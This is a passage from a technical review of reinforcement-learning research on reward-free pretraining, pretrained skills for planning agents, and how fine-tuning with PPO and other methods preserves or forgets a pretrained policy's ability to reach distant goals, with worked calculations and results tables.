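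The best of the fifty heads learned fastest because it already visited states near the goal. The single policy learned slowly at first because its behaviour was so varied, but it caught up as the best head's actions became less random, and the two ended at about the same success rate. Both clearly beat the random start within the ten million steps allowed.

A rough calculation shows why the two pretrained ants might end up performing equally well. If the generalist walks in one of ten directions at random and one of them leads to the goal, it succeeds in about 30 of a round's 300 episodes, which is plenty for PPO to learn from. A specialist that always walks the right way succeeds in nearly all 300. It starts far ahead, but both ants get enough reward to learn from, whereas an untrained ant may get none.

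This also explains how the fifty heads could give the better start even though the single policy covers flat ground more evenly. Entropy measures the whole collection before anyone knows the goal, while the choice of a head comes afterwards and uses the goal's reward. Choosing a head takes trials. One round of 300 ants would give each of the fifty heads six attempts, and a head that reaches the goal one time in ten would fail all six slightly more than half the time. If the goal is so far out that no head ever reaches it, the trials give no basis for choosing among the heads.

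### What pretraining costs

When De Paola and colleagues compared the pretrained ants with a random start, they gave each the same number of steps on the goal and didn't count the pretraining steps. This is common practice. In *URLB*, a benchmark for reward-free pretraining, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) set the standard at up to 2 million steps without a reward followed by 100,000 with one, while the random start gets only the 100,000. They don't count the reward-free steps because they treat that practice as available without limit. The table includes the pretraining steps.

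| | Pretraining steps | Steps on the task | Total with pretraining, relative to scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutti and colleagues, Ant Escape | 20 million | 2.5 million | 9 times |
| Mutti and colleagues, Ant Navigate | 20 million | 50 million | 1.4 times |
| De Paola and colleagues, distant goals | 120 million | 10 million | 13 times |
| Laskin and colleagues | 2 million | 0.1 million | 21 times |

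Navigate gives the fairest comparison. TRPO from random weights did badly even after 50 million steps on the task. The pretrained ant had 70 million steps in total, but another 20 million seem very unlikely to have closed the gap.

The benchmark results, however, favour training from scratch. Laskin and colleagues set 100 per cent as the score an agent reaches after training from scratch with the reward for 2 million steps. The best pretrained agents reached 40 to 70 per cent, using slightly more steps in total. On tasks where the agent received the body's coordinates instead of images, a randomly initialised agent was competitive with most of the pretrained ones even at 100,000 steps. In 9 of their 18 experiments, longer pretraining did not help or made things worse. Many of these tasks reward posture or speed at every step, however, so an untrained agent can learn from the reward straight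 away. Pretraining can help more when the reward is sparse. Later methods also made better use of long pretraining, and in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) performance kept improving up to about 4 million steps of it.

One pretraining run can be reused for many goals, so its steps are shared among them. If learning a goal from scratch takes X million steps, pretraining saves steps overall beyond 120/(X − 10) goals, which is three goals for X = 50 and twelve for X = 20. X is unknown for these ants because they still had not learned the distant goals when the longest run stopped at 15 million steps.

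Pretraining on flat ground took 120 million steps but only about 40 minutes, because a thousand ants ran at once and the network was updated only once per round. A 10-million-step PPO run with 300 ants took about 25 minutes, so pretraining took less time than fine-tuning for two goals. In the 65 minutes that pretraining and one fine-tuning run take together, an untrained ant could train for about 25 million steps. Time is arguably the better measure in simulation, but on a physical robot every step takes time and wears out the machine, so 120 million steps would be infeasible.

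The advantage from pretraining can last through long further training. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) compared pretrained agents with agents trained from scratch for up to a billion steps on a fixed set of tasks. Agents pretrained with the paper's method, which generates its own practice goals, stayed ahead throughout. Agents pretrained with DIAYN, an older method that learns a set of distinct skills, had at most a slight lead that soon disappeared.

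### Learning to walk or learning to explore

Coverage pretraining teaches the ant to walk, which it must do to spread out, and to go to many different places. An untrained ant can do neither, so we can't tell from its failure which missing ability was responsible.

An older experiment better separates the ability to walk from practice in covering ground. In *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016) pretrained a four-legged robot with eight joints to move to random nearby targets, with a dense reward for being close to the target. The policy had a low-level network that moved the legs and received information only about the body. A high-level network also received the target's position and sent the low-level network a new signal every ten steps. After pretraining, they froze the low-level network and replaced the high-level one with a new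 network, which they trained on a sparse reward for reaching a target. The robot could still walk and turn but had no practice in covering ground.

It quickly learned to reach targets whether the minimum starting distance was small or large. Robots trained from scratch learned a satisfactory policy only for the small distance, and made very little progress on the large one over 200,000 episodes, or up to 120 million steps. A fair test of the untrained ant in K-Myriad would need a similar number of steps, although the learning algorithm and the distances were different. This result makes it less likely that the untrained ant failed only because it had too few steps.

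Being able to walk seems to have been enough to produce exploration. When Heess and colleagues fed random signals to the trained low-level network, the robot wandered widely, but when they applied random torques directly to the joints, it covered far less ground. Random signals add up to long trips when each one lasts ten steps and moves a robot that can already walk, much as random moves did for the walker that kept each direction for ten steps.

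The pretraining task in this experiment also required the robot to reach a target, so it learned to steer as well as walk. Pretraining adds less when the reward is dense. In *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025), starting from pretrained weights improved sample efficiency by 36.2 per cent on legged-robot tasks such as walking and climbing, but improved final performance by only 4.3 per cent.

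The ants in K-Myriad reached similar final results from both pretrained starts, which suggests that on open ground most of the gain came from their shared ability to walk and get some distance from the starting point. Where each pretrained start tended to send the ants mainly affected how fast they learned. In a maze, walking would probably not be enough, since an ant that sets off at random soon meets a wall. De Paola and colleagues did not include an ant pretrained only to walk. Testing one on all four terrains would show how much coverage adds.

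## Pretrained exploration and pretrained skills tested at increasing distances

The pretrained ants in *K-Myriad* had learned to walk as well as to spread out and raise their state entropy, and their goals all lay in one distant ring. A grid world separates exploring from walking, because each action moves the agent one cell and there is no gait to learn. Researchers can also move the goal from one room away to four and then five without changing anything else. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues did this to test ROVER, the pretraining method they introduced in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. A second experiment from 2026 varies the distance for agents that plan with pretrained skills, which are short sequences of actions learned in advance.

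### Computing where a policy goes

ROVER trains a policy to spread its visits evenly, but it measures evenness differently from entropy. In the simplest case it minimises

J = Σ d(s)²

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s. J is the chance that two visits picked at random fall on the same state. The ant that spent 97 per cent of its time on one of four patches has J = 0.94, and the one that divided its time equally has J = 0.25. With N states, J exceeds the squared distance between the agent's visits and a perfectly even spread by exactly 1/N, so minimising one minimises the other.

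Two neighbouring cells are more alike than two cells in separate rooms, so the full version uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two states. J becomes the average similarity of two random visits, which equals the squared length (the "kernel norm") of the average feature vector of the visited states. ROVER learns the features by training a network to pick the true next state out of a batch, given the current state and action.

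MEPOL estimates a policy's coverage from recorded runs, whereas ROVER calculates it from a learned model of the moves. Let M be the matrix of chances that the policy takes the agent from each state to each other state. Applying M t times to the starting distribution gives the distribution after t steps, so

d = (1−γ)·(1 + γM + γ²M² + …)·start = (1−γ)·(1 − γM)⁻¹·start

by the same rule that sums 1 + x + x² + … to 1/(1−x). Suppose an agent starts in room A, moves to room B with probability p at each step and never comes back, with γ = 0.9. The formula puts its share of time in A at 0.1/(1 − 0.9(1−p)). If p is 0.5, it spends 18 per cent of its time in A and J is 0.70. If p is one in nine, it splits its time equally and J reaches its minimum of 0.5. Nobody has to run the agent to find this out, provided the model of its moves is right. ROVER also gets the gradient of J from the formula, which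 shows how to change the policy.

The objective favours directed movement over random wandering. Pratticò and colleagues compare two agents on a long line of cells. With γ = 0.99, the visits of an agent that always walks forwards spread over about 100 cells, and a random walker's spread over about seven.

### Why ROVER needs a sink

The model of the moves is fitted by regression on recorded data, and for a move unlike any in the data it predicts a feature vector close to zero. ROVER minimises a length, so visits to unknown places seem to add nothing to it, and the policy sends the agent there. Once the agent has collected data in those places, visits to them do add to the length. Meanwhile, older regions may have dropped out of the data, so visits to them seem to add nothing again, and the policy sends the agent back.

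Pratticò and colleagues deliberately made the policy go back and forth over the first few rooms by fitting the model to only the latest batch of data. A longer memory makes these swings milder, but the researchers expect them to return eventually because any memory is finite.

Their remedy is an imaginary "sink" state that the agent can enter but never leave. Whatever part of a predicted move the data do not account for goes into the sink, and the objective becomes

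J = (cost of visits to known states) + ε²m²

where m is the share of time in the sink and ε is a constant that the designer sets. If no two states count as similar, the sink costs the same as an evenly covered area of 1/ε² states. With ε = 0.1 that is 100 states. An agent that knew 100 states would do best, walls permitting, to spend half its time among them and half trying the unknown, and one that knew 900 would give the unknown 10 per cent. Without the sink (ε = 0) the unknown has no cost at all, and the best policy on paper abandons everything it knows. In the same severe test, ROVER with the sink expanded into new rooms and kept covering the old ones.

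### Goals in the first, fourth and fifth rooms

The main distance test used five rooms linked by a corridor, 109 cells in all. The agent could move up, down, left or right. It lost one point per step until it reached the goal, for at most 300 steps, so a return of −300 means it never arrived. Observations gave only a code for the current cell, so the pretrained agent could not gain from having learned to interpret images.

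Pratticò and colleagues trained agents on goals in the first, fourth and fifth rooms, five runs each, starting from either random weights or the ROVER policy. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method, which they adapted to discrete actions. Learning from random weights got much worse as the goal moved farther away, while learning from the ROVER policy took about the same time wherever the goal was.

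The paper reports this comparison as learning curves, but it also gives numbers for a reference run that started untrained. After 50,000 steps, DDPG from scratch averaged −11 for a goal in the second room, −160.5 for the fourth and −221.3 for the fifth. The best returns that any method achieved for those rooms were −11, −21 and −26. An average of −160.5 is exactly halfway between −21 and −300, the return for never arriving, so most likely half the runs had found a shortest route and the other half had never reached the goal. The figure for the fifth room fits about two successes in seven. Distance seems to have lowered the odds that a run learned to reach the goal at all, as expected from the chain of states, and had little effect on the runs that did.

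Pretraining took few steps by comparison. Pratticò and colleagues counted the pretraining steps until the policy visited 95 per cent of the cells within 20 episodes. It took 2,800 steps with three rooms, 7,800 with five and 10,800 with seven, or around 70 steps per cell. The number of steps grew in proportion to the size of the world, whereas an untrained agent on the chain needs exponentially more attempts as the goal gets farther away. They divide the steps by the number of cells because any cell could be a goal, which is generous to pretraining if someone only wants to reach one. But even if all 7,800 steps are counted towards a single goal, that is still about 42,000 fewer than were used by the agents that mostly failed to find the fifth room.

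With a dense reward, equal at each step to minus the distance to the target, and the goal in the fourth room, pretrained agents had no significant advantage over agents with random weights. This is good evidence that ROVER helped in the sparse-reward test by improving exploration.

With images as input, a ROVER start sped up learning for goals in the fourth and fifth rooms, both with DDPG and with soft actor-critic (SAC), another off-policy method. These agents also inherited the pretrained image-processing network, so some or all of the gain may come from that network, which helped by itself when the reward was dense.

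None of these runs used PPO. DDPG stores past moves and trains on them repeatedly, so it can learn from one chance arrival at the goal many more times than PPO can. An untrained PPO agent might therefore do even worse in the fifth room. It is harder to guess whether PPO would benefit as much from the ROVER start.

### ROVER against other kinds of exploration

Pratticò and colleagues compared ROVER with four other reward-free methods. Random network distillation (RND) gives a bonus for states where a network's predictions are poor, which tend to be unfamiliar states. State marginal matching (SMM) was also a baseline for Mutti and colleagues. Active pre-training (APT) is Liu and Abbeel's nearest-neighbour method. Contrastive intrinsic control (CIC) trains a set of behaviours that lead to distinguishable places.

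They fine-tuned the policies from all of these only in a smaller world, two seven-by-seven rooms joined by a single cell. Starting from the ROVER policy worked better there than starting from the other policies or from random weights. The other policies each tend to stay in one region, and how they would perform as the goal moved out to a fifth room remains untested.

For the five-room world there is a comparison of the data that each method gathered. Pratticò and colleagues took each method's recorded moves and trained new agents from the record alone, with no further steps in the world. They used two learners: DDPG, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which was built for fixed data and marks down actions that the data do not support. The average returns over seven runs were:

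| Method that gathered the data | CQL, room 2 | CQL, room 4 | CQL, room 5 | DDPG, room 2 | DDPG, room 4 | DDPG, room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −300 | −300 | −300 | −218 | −300 | −300 |
| SMM | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| APT | −11 | −300 | −300 | −135 | −300 | −300 |
| RND | −11 | −300 | −300 | −217 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC | −11 | −21 | −300 | −92 | −101 | −143 |
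| ROVER | −11 | −21 | −26 | −54 | −141 | −222 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the learner, even in a world this simple. With CQL, only ROVER's data were good enough to reach the fifth room. With DDPG, CIC's data did better than ROVER's for both distant goals, although results varied enormously between runs. The two datasets covered similar places, but CIC's was spread more evenly, while ROVER's was densest near the start and along the corridors. Apparently, CQL can piece together a route from densely covered stretches, while DDPG suffers more where data are sparse.

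The grid worlds in the study are very simple, and the largest had 153 cells. ROVER currently handles only discrete actions and has to invert a matrix that grows with the data it uses. The one test outside grids used a ball in a U-shaped maze, with pushes limited to four directions. The ROVER policy covered 83 per cent of the maze when it observed the ball's position and speed, but a policy that pushed at random covered 76 per cent, so the test gives little evidence of how well ROVER reaches places that are hard to reach.

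### Skills for a planner

ROVER changes where learning starts, but the agent still acts one step at a time and has to learn each goal from the reward. Pretrained skills replace single steps as the unit of action. Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Skill-JEPA* on agents that plan towards a goal instead of learning it.

These agents use a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. The model trains on recorded behaviour without any reward, and it predicts a compressed description of the next image rather than the image itself. This approach is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). To reach a goal given as a picture, a planner draws 300 random action sequences and uses the model to predict where each one ends. It keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, draws new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times before the agent moves.

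The random draws cause the trouble because they send unrelated commands to the ant's eight joints, whereas the ant in the recordings moves its legs in coordination. The model was not trained on anything like these commands, so its predictions are poor, and the planner picks the sequence whose outcome the model overestimates most.

Couso Coddou and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder together with the world model. It encodes each four-step stretch of recorded actions as a short list of numbers, called a skill, and decodes the skill into actions suited to the current state. A penalty during training pushes the skills towards a standard bell curve, and the planner draws from the same curve, so a random draw produces something like a stride.

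The main experiments used three world models on four standard tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, handling a cube and steering a two-link arm. A separate experiment used an ant in a maze. The results are average success rates.

| Goal | Raw actions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, 20 steps away | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| 40 steps | 67.6% | 82.7% |
| 60 steps | 51.5% | 71.4% |
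| 80 steps | 41.8% | 62.2% |
| Ant, 1 maze cell (32 steps) | 48.7% | 83.2% |
| 2 cells (52 steps) | 0.4% | 37.9% |
| 3 cells (64 steps) | 0% | 21.0% |
| 4 cells (84 steps) | 0% | 5.9% |

Part of the widening gap is expected, because small errors add up over longer trips. If an 80-step trip were four 20-step trips in a row, raw actions would succeed 56 per cent of the time and skills 70 per cent, a gap of 14 points compared with 5 at 20 steps. The measured gap is 20 points. For the ant, the same calculation gives a 24 per cent success rate for two one-cell trips in a row with raw actions, but the ant almost never succeeded. On the two-link arm, raw actions continued to work fairly well as distance increased, and skills made no real difference.

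This is a looser case of horizon generalisation, because the agents were not trained on the goals they were tested on, but the recordings could include long trips. The work also did not use PPO or any other form of learning from reward.

### Where the gain comes from

The four-step skills did not reduce the number of decisions needed to reach a goal, because the raw-action planner also chose four steps at a time. A goal 80 steps away was 20 decisions away for both planners.

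Couso Coddou and colleagues attribute the gain to the match between what the planner draws and what the model trained on, and they give a bound for it:

error on the planner's draws ≤ error on trained skills + B·√(½·KL)

Here B is the largest possible error and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained skills in a given state from the planner's bell curve. The training penalty keeps KL small. The bound covers only the first round of draws and a single prediction, so it motivates the design but does not prove that it works over 80 steps.

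The experiments are more convincing. Removing the penalty while keeping everything else the same made skills no better than raw actions on the cube task and clearly worse on the other three. This also rules out the explanation that skills win because they give the planner half as many numbers to search over, since skills without the penalty are the same size. The models with and without skills were about equally accurate on recorded actions. On samples drawn by the planner, the raw-action model's errors were several times larger than on recorded actions, while the skill model's errors grew less. The block-pushing task doesn't fit this pattern, because skills raised success on distant goals even though the model was no more accurate beyond 40 steps.

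One planner drew 9,000 sequences in a single round and took the best, without refining them. In the two-room task, at 80 steps, it succeeded 94 per cent of the time with skills and 44 per cent with raw actions. The planner that refined its draws over 30 rounds succeeded only 69 per cent of the time with skills, perhaps because refinement moved the search away from the kind of action the model was trained on.

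### When longer actions do shorten the trip

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives two reasons why planning in longer units helps. A model that predicts ten steps at a time needs eight predictions to look 80 steps ahead, while a one-step model needs 80, so its errors have fewer chances to build up. The planner also has fewer choices to make, which leaves far fewer plans to search because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of choices.

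The method uses two world models. One predicts far ahead from a compressed sequence of actions, and its first predicted state becomes a nearby target for an ordinary planner that works in short steps. On the block-pushing task, the ordinary planner alone succeeded 84, 55 and 17 per cent of the time for goals 25, 50 and 75 steps away. Adding the long-range model raised success to 89, 78 and 61 per cent. In mazes not used in training, success on the longest routes rose from 44 to 83 per cent. A real robot arm's success at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere, which requires the arm to first move away from its final position, rose from 0 to 70 per cent.

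Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had much less success with the same idea. They added a long-range model to a small world model that they had already trained and frozen. On the block-pushing task at the same three distances, the original planner succeeded 94.0, 52.7 and 18.0 per cent of the time, and the version with the long-range model succeeded 89.3, 38.7 and 15.3 per cent of the time. The long-range search had found actions whose predicted end point lay almost exactly on the goal but which passed through a midpoint that made no sense as a target. When Caselli and colleagues gave the frozen planner real midpoints from recorded trips, it succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time at 50 steps.

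They then kept the search close to long actions that occurred in the recordings. Success rose to 64.0 per cent at 50 steps and 32.7 per cent at 75, each with the better of two ways of carrying out the plan. So long actions helped only when the planner chose among those the model had learned to predict, the same condition that made four-step skills work.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) raised success in an ant maze from 18 to 73 per cent with three levels of prediction, each looking twice as far ahead as the one below. Longer steps account for only part of this, since a version with the same time scales but a single shared description of the world got only a little over half as far. The rest comes from how the levels measure progress. In the lowest level's description, nearly every place beyond the ant's surroundings is equally far from the goal, so the planner can't tell which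 way leads closer. The higher levels leave out the details of the legs, and their distances rise smoothly along the corridors.

### Moving a walking policy to a new maze

Once an ant has learned a policy for walking to any nearby spot, navigating a maze becomes more like moving on a grid, where each decision takes the ant to a neighbouring place. If the policy also works in other mazes, the ant has to learn it only once.

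*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (2019) tested how much low-level skills contribute on their own. The agent had a high-level policy that chose among the skills, which received no information about the surroundings. In new but similar tasks, an agent that kept only the skills and learned a new high-level policy trained significantly faster than one that started from scratch. The skills still worked in a different maze because they had never depended on one maze's walls or coordinates.

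*Policy Transfer for Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, adds a way to choose where the ant should go next. Its algorithm, PROMO, reuses a pretrained low-level policy in the new environment, along with a learned model of what that policy can reach. PROMO uses the model to choose landmarks that the policy can reach from the previous landmark and that give it access to a large new area. On an ant maze and a three-dimensional reaching task, PROMO needed a third to a quarter as much experience as the best existing methods and ended with higher success rates. The experience figures exclude the one-time pretraining of the low-level policy. The comparison is also with other two-level methods that place landmarks differently, so the improvement comes from both the pretrained walk and the better landmarks.

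## What fine-tuning keeps and loses of a pretrained policy's reach

The pretrained ants in *K-Myriad* and the object-search robots in *PIRLNav* learned new skills from a reward, using the same network that held their old ones. This can erase some of what they learned in pretraining. The ability to act far from the start is most at risk, because the agent rarely gets there early in fine-tuning and so collects little data that would preserve it.

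### Close states and far states

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide the states of a task into CLOSE and FAR. The agent visits CLOSE states from the beginning, but reaches FAR states only after it has learned to get past the CLOSE ones. Suppose a pretrained policy already behaves well in FAR. While it learns CLOSE, nearly every batch of data comes from CLOSE, and the updates change weights that its behaviour in FAR also depends on. By the time it reaches FAR, it may no longer behave well there.

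A policy stored as a table would forget nothing about states the agent doesn't visit during fine-tuning, because their gradient is zero. Forgetting happens because states share weights, and two weights are enough to cause it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a line must walk right to an apple M cells away and then left to get home, earning 1 for each step in the correct direction and −1 for each wrong one. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and its probability of stepping right is σ(w·o + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The researchers pretrained it on the way back only and then fine-tuned it on the whole trip.

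Suppose c = 0.1, and pretraining starts from zero weights and stops when the agent steps right only 0.7 per cent of the time on the way back. Because the observation is so small, nearly all the learning has gone into b, which has the same effect in both directions. To fetch the apple, the agent has to raise b again. By the time it steps right 65 per cent of the time on the way out, about enough to reach an apple 30 cells away in the 100 steps allowed, it also steps right 60 per cent of the time on the way back and drifts away from home. With c = 1, the changes to w and b cancel on the way back, and the agent keeps its old skill. In the actual experiments, forgetting grew as the apple moved farther away and as c got smaller.

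### Two gaps, three tests

Wołczyk and colleagues describe two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the agent pretrained on FAR and never learned CLOSE. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that could handle both, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches FAR. A coverage-pretrained ant that reaches the goal region once in a hundred episodes is much like the flawed copy.

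One test of the coverage gap used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy did the last two tasks perfectly but could not do the first two. After ordinary fine-tuning with SAC, it was almost indistinguishable from a policy trained from scratch. Its success rate on the last task fell to zero within 100,000 steps, before it had learned the first two.

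The same thing happened with PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. The agent pretrained on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then had to play from Room 1. During fine-tuning, its success rate when placed directly in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but it never fully recovered.

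*NetHack*, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, was the example of the imperfect cloning gap. The pretrained policy had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded moves, but it rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning used an asynchronous version of PPO.

| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 5,218 | – |
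| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with a weight penalty | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with replay of the expert's games | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the old policy | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Fine-tuning alone destroyed almost 90 per cent of the score and left the agent worse off than one that had never pretrained.

### Remedies

The remedies in the last three rows come from research on networks that learn several tasks in turn. The weight penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, adds

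Σ Fᵢ·(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

to the training loss, where θᵢ* is the pretrained value of weight i, θᵢ its present value and Fᵢ an estimate of how much the old policy's behaviour depends on that weight. Replay by behaviour cloning stores states from the expert's or the pretrained agent's runs and penalises the new policy for choosing differently there. Kickstarting applies nearly the same penalty, but at the states that the agent currently visits.

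The penalty's effect depends on where it applies. Kickstarting did best in NetHack, where the old policy was decent everywhere. It failed completely on the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge, because it pulled the agent towards the old policy's behaviour in CLOSE, where that policy had learned nothing useful. Even in NetHack, it had trouble preserving the ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, since the agent didn't go there early in training. Replay kept training the agent on the puzzle. It was also the best method on the robot arm, where the agent completed all four jobs 80 per cent of the time. As few as 100 stored samples were enough to keep performance good.

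Wołczyk and colleagues also varied how much the arm had to learn before it got to the jobs it knew. They measured forward transfer, which is 0 if the pretrained agent learns a job no faster than an untrained one and 1 if it succeeds at that job throughout. These are the results for pushing an object around a wall:

| New jobs before the known ones | Fine-tuning alone | Weight penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
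| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

With fine-tuning alone, the benefit was small even after one new job, and its uncertainty range includes zero, so the downward trend in that column is weak evidence by itself. The difference between the columns is much clearer.

When the known jobs came first in the sequence, there was no forgetting, and ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the remedies or slightly better. That may be why the ants in *K-Myriad* kept their advantage. An ant uses its gait from the first step, so it practices the gait in every batch. It could more easily lose a skill it needs only later, such as climbing out of a cave at the far end.

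A penalty for departing from the pretrained policy protects what that policy does well, but it also prevents improvement where the policy is poor, and it may not be obvious which states to protect. But training without the penalty can be worse. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Video PreTraining, an agent that first learned from videos of people playing Minecraft. Without a penalty tying it to the pretrained model, its training collapsed after some initial progress.

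### Learning rate, clipping and passes over the data

People who fine-tune with PPO often use a lower learning rate, a smaller clipping range ε and fewer passes over each batch, all of which reduce how far the policy moves before it collects fresh data. *Experience-Efficient Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Pre-Training* (2025) uses a lower learning rate for the pretrained part of its PPO network, to preserve some of the features that part has already learned.

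These settings slow forgetting but don't specifically target it. PPO's clip compares the new and old policies only at states in the current batch, so if the batch has no FAR states, the clip doesn't limit how much the policy changes there. The plain fine-tuning runs in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge used ε = 0.1, half the usual value, and a learning rate of 0.0001, and their policies still forgot.

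How far fine-tuning can move the weights also depends on the number of updates. *DiPLO* (Omar, Sanokowski et al., 2026) fine-tuned a humanoid robot's motion planner at a learning rate of 0.000001, with two passes over each batch. That is a tenth of the rate in *K-Myriad*, but by my count of its batches, *DiPLO* made about 320,000 updates, so a weight could move by roughly 0.3, compared with 0.05 for the ants.

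Sparse rewards can also damage a pretrained policy, because a batch in which no episode reaches the goal pushes the policy in a random direction. A bonus for random actions then steadily pushes it away from what it learned in pretraining. Wołczyk and colleagues switched this bonus off in NetHack whenever they used a remedy for forgetting.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on language models and robot models that had learned a new task about equally well. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities, and forgetting was greater the further the policy had moved from the original, as measured on the new task. This is reassuring for an agent that already visits most of the states it needs, but a small change in those states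 doesn't rule out a large change in states the agent has stopped visiting.

### Carrying over the value network

Pretraining often supplies only the policy, so PPO's value network starts at random. The network's early advantage estimates are misleading and can damage a good policy. *PIRLNav* therefore first trained the value network with the policy frozen.

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, pretrained both the policy and the value network. They cloned the policy from an expert that reached 65 per cent of a target return. They then ran the cloned policy and trained the value network to predict the return that followed each state. They used the clone's returns rather than the expert's because a clone doesn't perform exactly like its expert. PPO then continued training until the policy reached the target, for at most a million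 steps. The table shows how many steps, in thousands, it took to reach the target on five of the 15 simulated tasks, including the steps used for demonstrations and trial runs.

| Task | Random start | Pretrained policy | Pretrained policy and value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 544 | 191 | 99 |
| Hopper | 588 | 87 | 31 |
| Walker2D | not reached | 191 | 56 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | not reached | 210 | 106 |
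| Humanoid | not reached | 52 | 53 |

Pretraining both the policy and value networks cut the steps needed to reach the target by 86.1 per cent on average compared with a random start. That average covers only the six tasks in which the random start reached the target, so it leaves out the nine where pretraining arguably mattered most. Compared with pretraining the policy alone, pretraining both cut the steps by an average of 30.9 per cent over all 15 tasks, although three tasks did not gain. With only the policy pretrained, the ant and Walker2D fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps. Pretraining the value network as well reduced this kind of forgetting in some tasks.

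The totals leave out the steps used to train the expert, so they show the saving for someone who already has one. The standard ant task also rewards running forwards rather than reaching a particular place, so the experiment measures learning speed and doesn't directly test whether a policy can reach distant goals.

Results differ for off-policy methods. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained policy on six robot-arm tasks with either a pretrained or a randomly initialised Q-function, which estimates the return after each possible action. Pretraining the Q-function helped little or not at all, and sometimes hurt. Even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time, its Q-function ranked actions differently from the one that fine-tuning eventually learned.

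I think the two results are compatible. PPO's value network predicts how well the current policy will do, and fine-tuning starts from the pretrained policy, so a pretrained estimate has the right target. An off-policy learner uses its Q-function to pick better actions than the pretrained policy would, so it needs the values of a policy that doesn't exist yet. It can also learn those values quickly from stored data. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts with a fresh Q-function and a warm-up lasting 0.5 per cent of training, and by the end of the warm-up the Q-function already influences the policy substantially.

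Coverage pretraining has no reward, so a value network has no returns to predict until someone sets a goal. An ant pretrained this way could still use the method of Kernbach and colleagues, walking around with its policy frozen while the value network learns from the returns. If none of the walks reached the goal, the network would learn to predict zero everywhere, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the ant reach the goal.

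### Carrying over only the eyes

A robot that works from camera images has a third part to carry over, the visual encoder, which turns pixels into a short list of numbers. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) pretrained encoders in several ways and passed only the encoder to PPO, so the policy and value layers above it started from random weights. On three robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 86.4 per cent with a random encoder, 94.0 per cent with one pretrained by imitation and 96.8 per cent with their own method, which trains the encoder to help predict the value of actions.

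Nearly all of the gain came from fitting a square nut onto a peg, where success rose from 64.2 to 93.8 per cent. Policies with a random encoder almost solved the other two tasks. Each method had only three runs, and the random encoder's results on the nut task varied a lot between them.

However, every PPO run began with 50,000 steps of imitation learning, which trained the policy and the encoder on demonstrations, so even the "random" start was not from scratch. An encoder alone does not determine how an agent acts. With random layers above it, a robot would still move its arm aimlessly even if it saw the nut well, and an ant would stay near its starting point. The imitation steps supplied the reach, and the encoder made that reach easier to improve.

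Wołczyk and colleagues found something similar when they reset the last layer of the robot arm's policy and Q-networks, which made the pretrained policy random but kept the features in the earlier layers. Agents that used remedies still learned faster than an untrained one, though more slowly than agents that kept the whole policy. The policy therefore seems to matter most for reaching distant goals. The value network helps protect the policy in PPO, and the encoder matters when the agent has to learn to process visual input.

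### Fine-tuned goals beyond the demonstrations

In a study by Omar and colleagues, fine-tuning kept and improved a policy's reach. Their humanoid robot had to pick up a box, carry it and put it down at a given position and orientation. The data came from 29 demonstrations, 2.7 minutes in all, with goals at most 1.9 metres away. A planner generates the next 1.28 seconds of body and box motion, and a separate tracking policy turns this into joint commands. They pretrained both, then froze the tracker and fine-tuned the planner with a variant of PPO.

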